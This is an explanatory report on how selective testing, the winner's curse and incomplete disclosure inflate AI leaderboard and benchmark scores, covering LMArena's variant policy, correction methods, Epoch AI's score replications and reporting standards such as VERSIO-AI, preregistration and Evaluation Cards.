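Under the appendix's assumptions, most of the gain is real. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has one of 6.3, true differences account for about 91% of the variance in the measured scores. The best of 50 variants would gain about 47 points by the exact calculation, of which about 43 would be a real advantage with voters and 4 would be luck. Most of what Singh and colleagues call bias would therefore remain if LMArena tested the winner again.

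A variant that voters prefer isn't necessarily better at anything else. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the Llama 4 Maverick model on its leaderboard was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the downloadable version. The first score may have been accurate for the customised version, but it was a poor guide to the downloadable one.

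Singh and colleagues also trained a model on increasing amounts of data from the leaderboard. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, didn't improve. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

Unequal access would also distort comparisons between companies. If one company picks the best of 27 variants and another submits its only one, the first can rank higher even when its typical variant is worse. Singh and colleagues believe only some companies knew they could do this. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and allowed everyone to do the same. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

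### What changed on the leaderboard

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private score, ban companies from withdrawing results and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena labelled the affected scores instead. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published on 27 May, if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score was "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. LMArena (since renamed Arena) broadened the rule on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Any model that a company tests anonymously and then releases now has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes.

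Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test multiple variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. It doesn't require them to disclose how many they tried. For public models, however, a company can't stop a test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

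New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, and they do so faster if the old votes are discarded. Suppose luck added 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes and weights all votes equally, 6.6 of those points remain. Getting down to 1 point would take 30,000 new votes. If Arena discards the old votes, all 11 points disappear at once, although the new score is noisier at first. Arena did something like this in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

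### Why the top score is usually too high

Selection also affects leaderboards where every company submits a single model and hides nothing. The model in first place is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of the effect by repeatedly re-creating a leaderboard from part of its own data. For SWE-bench Verified, they draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank all 173 models on them. They then subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw. They average this difference over 5,000 draws and scale it down, because a score based on 500 tasks is less noisy than one based on 268.

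The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections for first place range from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

A correction of 0.9 points is small for a comparison of 173 models. The standard error of the top score is about 1.8 points, so even the higher scorer of two equally good, independent models would gain about 1 point from luck, on average. Most of the 173 models have little chance of coming first, and those that could probably solve many of the same tasks.

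The inflation is still large compared with the usual gap between one record and the next. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven records weren't necessarily false, because luck had probably inflated the previous record too, and some of the inflation cancels out when one record is subtracted from the other. But it is a good reason to ignore small differences between the top scores, and Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the leading group.

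Their correction covers only the entries on the leaderboard. If a company chose its entry from ten private variants, the other nine aren't in the data, so the correction can't allow for them.

### How many hidden variants a lead could survive

A reader who doesn't know how many variants a company tested can instead calculate how many it would have had to test before its lead stopped being convincing. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) gives a method for this. Suppose a company's model scores 70% on the contract benchmark and a rival's scores 65%.

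1. Divide the lead by its standard error to get z. Both models answered the same questions, so their scores are correlated, and outsiders can estimate this correlation, ρ_b, from the models' published answers. If it is 0.5, the standard error of the lead is about 2.1 points and z is about 2.4. A lead passes an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level if z is above 1.645.

2. Assume that none of the company's variants is truly better than the rival. The worst case is that they are all exactly as good, since a weaker variant would be less likely to produce a large lead by luck.

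3. Calculate the chance that the best of k such variants would lead by at least as much as the published model does. If both models' scores have a standard error of 1 and the lead is m, this chance is the average of 1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))^k over all values of G. G is the luck that affects every variant's lead equally, including the rival's own luck. It has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b, where ρ_w is the correlation between the company's variants.

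4. Find the largest k for which that chance is no more than 5%. In this example, if ρ_w is also 0.5, the answer is eight. The 5-point lead would survive eight hidden variants but not nine.

Nobody outside the company knows ρ_w, so Yang and Chen repeat the last two steps for a range of values and plot the results as a curve. The more alike the variants are, the more of them the company could have tested before picking the best one would be enough to explain its lead. If the variants all gave the same answers, testing more of them would make no difference.

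The method needs a lower limit on the correlation between any two variants. An average isn't enough, because 20 near-identical variants and one unusual one have a high average correlation, but the unusual one still gives the company another real chance of a lucky score.

### Which correlation to use

The correlation should also be calculated for the score that the leaderboard uses. In one family of small Qwen models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. GSM8K has 1,319 questions and MMLU has 14,042, but each counts for half of the average, so GSM8K, which is noisier, accounts for 91% of the variance in the combined score. The variants' correlation was 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU, and weighting these by variance gives roughly 0.46.

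Using too high a correlation would understate the effect of selection. For ten variants on the contract benchmark, the expected gain is about 1 point at a correlation of 0.90 and 2.3 points at 0.46.

Even the 0.46 depends on an assumption about how the questions vary. When Yang and Chen treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a block, to allow for similarities between questions within a subject, the correlation rose to 0.92. A reader with only the published scores can't tell which figure is right for a company's private variants, so it makes sense to try several.

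### What the method finds on a real leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by their average on six benchmarks. Of 394 claims that one model was better than the next-ranked model from another provider, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden variants. The median z was 0.17, about a tenth of what the ordinary test requires.

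This result is stronger evidence of crowded leaderboards than of private testing. The list has 395 models, so neighbours have almost the same score, and a lead that fails the test may still be real. If every gap were equal to the median and the standard errors were similar, a lead of about ten places would pass the ordinary test.

The table gives the results for five leading claims on the two versions of the leaderboard, assuming 27 hidden variants. That number comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and Yang and Chen have no evidence that anyone tested 27 variants for this leaderboard. The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of variants. It works however correlated the variants' results are, but it can be too strict when the variants are alike.

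| Claim | z | No hidden variants | 27 variants, Bonferroni | 27 variants, correlation at least 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, rank 1 | 2.61 | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| Version 1, rank 2 | 3.26 | Supported | Supported | Method doesn't apply |
| Version 1, rank 3 | 1.81 | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| Version 2, rank 1 | 2.44 | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
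| Version 2, rank 4 | 3.01 | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The top claim on version 1 depends most on what a reader assumes. It survives 13 to 17 hidden variants if the correlation is at least 0.42 to 0.56, and 27 if it is at least 0.689. Those figures treat ρ_b and the standard error as known, but both are estimates, and selection may have affected them. When Yang and Chen account for this, the claim needs a correlation of at least 0.849 to survive 27 variants. The highest minimum correlation they measured in comparable families of public models was 0.792.

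The method doesn't apply to the second claim on version 1 because the rival model's scores are too closely correlated with those of the company's own model. The correlation is 0.874, and the calculation then requires the company's variants to have a correlation of at least 0.748 with one another. The claim passes the Bonferroni test, so "doesn't apply" shouldn't count against it.

Yang and Chen assume that the leads follow a bell curve, that the questions are independent, that the rival is fixed in advance, and that the company decided on its set of variants before seeing any scores. A company that uses each result to design the next variant is searching more effectively than the method allows for, so its lead could be less reliable than the curve indicates. The curve also doesn't show how many variants the company tested, and a lead that would survive only two hidden variants is still sound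 if there were none.

### Rosenthal's file drawer

A 1979 paper by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave Yang and Chen the idea of working backwards. Rosenthal worried that journals published studies with positive results while studies that found nothing stayed in researchers' file drawers. Since nobody could count the hidden studies, he calculated how many it would take to overturn the published finding.

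Suppose five published studies each have a z of 2. Their combined z is the sum of these values divided by the square root of the number of studies, which is 10/√5, or about 4.5. If there are also X hidden studies whose results average zero, the combined z falls to 10/√(5 + X). It drops just below 1.645 when X reaches 32. A reader can then judge whether 32 hidden studies are plausible.

Rosenthal's number can be too reassuring because it assumes that the hidden studies average zero. If researchers hid studies because the results were unfavourable, the hidden average would be below zero, and fewer studies would be enough to overturn the finding. Yang and Chen avoid this problem by treating the published score as the highest of the set, so every hidden score is lower, but they have to make an assumption about how similar the hidden variants are.

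### Epoch AI's check on developers' scores

If developers routinely published lucky scores, independent testers should get lower ones. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA Diamond scores tests this with one model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
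| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. This is good evidence against large, systematic exaggeration, at least on this benchmark. If developers were making up scores or regularly using settings that nobody else could reproduce, some of these differences should be much bigger.

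Epoch AI's check is worse at detecting small gains, because a difference has to be at least about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so for a model that scores 85%, picking the best of ten independent variants would add about 3.9 points on average, or 2.8 if the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.5. The check would usually miss gains of that size.

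Combining the models helps a little. Mistral's published score came from an outside tester, which leaves seven models with scores from their developers. The developer's score was higher for six of them, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.1. The results are therefore consistent with no exaggeration, but also with most developers gaining a point or two from selection.

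Rerunning a model on the same questions also removes only some of the luck. Suppose a developer picks the variant that happens to suit these 198 questions best. That variant will do well on them again when Epoch AI runs it, so both scores will be too high and will agree. If the luck divides as in Miller's example, the rerun would remove about 2.6 of the 3.9 points and leave 1.3. Detecting the rest would require new questions, which would also help reveal contamination.

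The choice of models also limits the comparison. Epoch AI used the best-performing model it had tested from each developer, which excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's score and Epoch AI's differ by 10 points. A gap that large would easily have failed the test, though Epoch AI attributes it to settings.

Leaving whole benchmarks out of an announcement can have a similar effect, and this comparison can't detect the omission. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival on 20 benchmarks, and the measured difference on each has a standard error of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the five most favourable results, its model will appear to lead by an average of 2.4 points. In the 15 results it left out, the rival would be ahead by an average of 0.8 points. Using different benchmarks makes this worse, because luck on one is mostly unrelated to luck on another.

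## Reporting results so that they stay usable

Most of the information readers need to interpret a score takes evaluators almost no effort to record during a test, but is hard or impossible to recover a year later.

### Recording the model, the software and the date

An evaluator should first report the model snapshot, using the provider's exact name for it, and the dates of the first and last runs. If the evaluator used an alias such as "gpt-4o", the dates help identify the snapshot only if the provider announces when it switches the alias to a new one.

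Reports also need to identify the test software exactly. Agents usually work inside a container, a packaged copy of an operating system and the tools a task requires. Evaluators often identify the container by a tag such as "latest", which its maintainers can move to a new version at any time. A digest, an identifier computed from the container's contents, is safer because it changes whenever the contents change.

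None of the eight agent-benchmark papers in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit gave a digest. The audit also covered four older static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs without tools. Each paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none in each of five categories. Its overall score is the average of its scores in the categories that apply.

| Category | Agent papers (8) | Static papers (4) |
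|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, version and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Leaving out the scaffold category lowers the agent average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this category pulls the average down. The gap between the static and agent averages comes from the categories for benchmark version, cost and failures. Some of the cost gap comes from uneven marking. MBPP, a static coding benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero for reporting similar information. Marking MBPP the same way as SWE-bench would lower the static average to 0.59.

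One person did the scoring, and for two agent papers that person relied on the abstract and the code repository, so those scores may be too low. Twelve papers are also too few to represent the wider literature. Every zero came from an omission rather than a false statement, which is the most useful finding for an evaluator because software can prevent omissions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi released a template for recording a run, with patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agents save a record automatically.

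### Wording the conclusion for the model tested

Gringras and Salahshoor published a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, alongside their audit of academic evaluations. It is meant for ordinary tests of a named model, which the existing checklists for clinical trials and prediction models don't cover.

| Part | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Identification | Exact model version; provider and access method; test dates |
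| Context | The model's tier and why they chose it; whether the claim is about the frontier, models in everyday use or one tier; what they compared the model with |
| Settings | Reasoning mode; reasoning effort; tools; scaffold; prompting |
| Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

Three of the items form a minimum called the Core 3: the model version, the type of claim and the reasoning mode. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject papers without them before peer review. They estimate that the three items add about 500 characters, or two sentences.

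Their invented clinical study concluded that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis." With some made-up details, its authors could have written this instead:

> In March 2026 we gave 100 written cases to GPT-4o mini (gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18), a low-cost model, through OpenAI's API. We used one plain prompt per case, with no tools or web search, and the model named the correct diagnosis in 41 cases. It has no reasoning mode, and we did not test more capable models.

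This takes about 300 characters and covers the Core 3, along with the date, access method, tools and prompting. A journalist could still turn it into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", but only by deleting the model's name.

The Core 3 should also include the test date. A model described as "frontier" in March may no longer be by June, so readers need the date to check the claim. The separate VERSIO-AI specification requires at least the model version and the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two minimums. Until they do, authors can report all four items.

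### Listing every run and every model left out

Suppose the contract group has tested several models and is deciding what to publish. It could include a short log so that readers can see what happened to every run.

| Model | What happened | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | One complete run, 70% | The score |
| Rival A | First run stopped at question 310 when the connection failed; second run scored 74% | The second score, and the reason for repeating the run |
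| Rival B | One complete run, 22%, with most answers in the wrong format | The score and the number of format errors |
| Rival C | Not tested because it was too expensive | The model's name and the reason |

A reason for dropping a run is most convincing if it would have applied whatever the score. A lost connection usually meets that test, but "the prompt didn't suit the model" may not if the group only looked for a problem after seeing a score of 22%.

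The last row saves readers from guessing why a model is missing. An evaluator can do the same in a few lines for all the leading models available on the test date.

Even published results tend to disappear when others summarise them. An earlier leaderboard dataset had taken 295 best results from 43 machine-learning papers. *METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) recorded 3,568 results from the same papers and labelled each as a baseline (1,919), the paper's proposed method (809) or a variation on that method (840).

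The extra results can change what a reader decides. In one example, a baseline scores 90.20 on a language task and the best method scores 91.62. A company might prefer the baseline if it is much cheaper to run, but a leaderboard with only the best results wouldn't include it. The extra results also give readers some idea of how many alternatives researchers tried before choosing a winner.

Collecting all this took a lot of human work. When Timmer and colleagues asked language models to extract the full records, the best model got an F1 score (which combines accuracy and completeness) of 49% with a list of possible answers and 30% without one. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better, but they still can't extract runs that researchers left out of their papers.

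### Registering runs before they happen

Advance registration can reveal missing runs. The evaluator writes a plan and submits it to a service that timestamps it, then runs the tests and publishes the results alongside the plan. If the contract group registers three runs on each of four models and later reports only five runs, readers know to ask about the other seven.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase procedure for preregistering evaluations. The evaluator registers the goals, methods and analysis before collecting any data, and finishes with a report that explains every departure from the plan. The evaluator may depart from the plan because the purpose is to make departures visible. The plan can be public, or private with access for a review board or another trusted party.

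Pre-registering a capability evaluation is difficult because nobody knows the best scaffold before trying a few. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* addresses a similar difficulty by splitting registration into two stages. Researchers register the problem, data and metrics before training a model, then register the finished method before opening the test data. An evaluator could register the tasks, scoring and exclusion rules first, work on elicitation with practice tasks, and then register the final scaffold before starting the real test.

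The choice of models needs similar flexibility. A plan that names today's best model may be out of date when testing starts, so researchers could instead specify a rule for choosing models, such as "the highest-ranked public model from each of five developers on the first day of testing".

Evaluators can easily cheat registration if they can run the test privately before registering. Carro and colleagues suggest asking outsiders for feedback on the plan, since someone who has already finished the runs can't easily accept changes. This works less well for a developer that can test its own model at any time. A leaderboard operator is in a better position because private variants have to pass through its system. If Arena published an entry for every variant a company submitted, readers would know how many there were.

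Some evaluators register their plans. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said it uses pre-registration to speed up its work while maintaining quality. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also describes an aim to define in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold. Outsiders can use such plans to detect missing results only if they can see the plans. Gringras and Salahshoor cite two randomised trials of AI in medicine, published in 2026, that were registered in advance and identified the models they used.

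Their own audit shows what registration can reveal. The registered plan required them to stop if two people identifying each paper's main model had an agreement score below 0.80. The score was 0.68, but they continued. They explain that a different calculation had given 0.90 at the time, and that they later changed the rule for choosing the model without repeating the human check. They also replaced the language model named in the plan with a cheaper one. Without the plan, readers couldn't have checked whether they had reported all their changes.

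PREP-Eval itself has been tested less. Carro and colleagues apply it to six cases, but five are existing studies that they rewrote to fit the procedure and the sixth is hypothetical. Manifund's *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims* describes a tool for proving that an evaluator set the criteria before seeing the results. By late August 2026, the project had only reached a first conversation about a pilot.

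### Publishing early and correcting by version

A team that posts a preprint can add newer models in later, numbered versions. It should keep the old versions available and explain what changed. Writing only "updated results" isn't enough, because a corrected score, a repaired question and a newly tested model affect readers differently.

In September 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor released a new version of their paper that includes a statistical test they had registered but left out of the first version, and it mentions the omission. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group that runs a public database of evaluation results, keeps dated snapshots of the whole database and doesn't edit old ones, so anyone who cites a snapshot can go back to the same data later.

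Evaluators should also save each reply and its score. If someone finds a faulty question after a model is withdrawn, the evaluator can still remove the question and recalculate the result, as METR did when it corrected its time horizons in March.

### What Evaluation Cards found

The EvalEval Coalition's database grew out of a project that Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation Cards*. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, which contained 730 separate recommendations, and interviewed people who produce or use evaluations (12 according to the body of the paper, 10 according to the abstract). They then combined existing descriptions of benchmarks, records of runs and information about models. Part of the work was matching names, since "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another may refer to the same model.

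Each card has four signals to help readers judge a result.

| Signal | What it shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings needed to repeat the run are present | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How many of 28 documentation fields have an entry | Measures whether information is present, not whether the test is rigorous |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the result, and the benchmark's known risks | Relies on reporters to describe their own relationship to the developer |
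| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters | Ignores sampling error |

The paper covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The number of results is 101,843 in its abstract but 101,955 in its body and in the EvalEval Coalition's June 2026 snapshot. This small discrepancy shows why figures need a version.

At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum reply length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' contained 16.6% of them on average.

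These figures cover only what was recorded in the database, which may omit settings reported in a paper's appendix. The same problem affects the finding that the median benchmark was only 10.7% complete, or 3 fields out of 28. Reuel and colleagues had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably had no description in the database, even if its creators had documented it well elsewhere.

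More worryingly, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party, so readers usually had no independent score for comparison. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Noise could explain some of those differences on small benchmarks, but probably not all of them.

The EvalEval Coalition leaves a cell empty if a developer hasn't published a score, and never fills it with an estimate. This avoids inventing data, but readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the benchmark or hid a bad result unless the developer says which.

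### What fuller reporting costs

Writing two extra sentences takes little time, but checking and explaining every run takes longer. The AI Security Institute estimates that its lightest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Evaluators also spend more time when they have to copy the same details into several forms, which is another reason to have the test software save those details automatically.

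Confidentiality limits what evaluators such as the AI Security Institute can publish. In many cases they could still publish the number of runs and explain any omissions, much as an evaluator can disclose that a company redacted a report. If even the existence of a test is secret, registering it privately would at least let an authorised reviewer check the record later.

Re-running old models on a new version of a benchmark costs money too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a full run of a large agent benchmark costs thousands of dollars per model. Testing the old models on a random sample of the new questions costs less. If the contract group replaces its 500 questions, it could test the original model on 100 of the new ones for about a fifth of the price. The standard error would be about 4.6 points, so the group could detect that the new questions are 15 points harder, but not that they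 are 5 points harder.

Academic groups may struggle to pay for an initial test, and even more so for a repeat. Gringras and Salahshoor recommend that grants cover access to current models, because researchers without that money may use older, free ones. Better disclosure would let readers know that a model was old, but it wouldn't help the researchers test a newer one.

A test can be fully disclosed and still be unsound. The contract group could record every setting, register its plan and publish every run, yet learn nothing useful if the model had seen all the questions in training. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore treat disclosure as necessary for trust but not sufficient. Carro and colleagues warn that a form completed after the test can make questionable methods look respectable.

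### Do checklists change what evaluators do?

There is little direct evidence that checklists have changed AI evaluation. VERSIO-AI is too new for anyone to measure its effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), an older standard, covers reports on whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, but it came out only two months after the standard, too soon to show whether the reports had changed in response.

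Similar efforts have had mixed results. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that machine-learning researchers gradually adopted model cards, which describe a trained model, and a checklist for reproducible research. Reuel and colleagues say that forms people have to fill in by hand have generally not caught on. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an index of how open developers are about their models, on which the average score fell from 58 to 40 over its last two editions.

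The evidence for advance registration is better, but it comes from other fields. Carro and colleagues cite research from medicine and psychology in which registration tended to reduce false positives. Medicine also has regulators that can require registration before a trial begins, whereas AI developers can usually choose whether to register a capability test.

Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. An improvement wouldn't prove that the VERSIO-AI checklist had worked, because reporting was already getting better. The share of full-text papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026, although reporting of test dates showed no clear trend. Comparing journals that adopt the checklist with similar journals that don't would be a fairer test.
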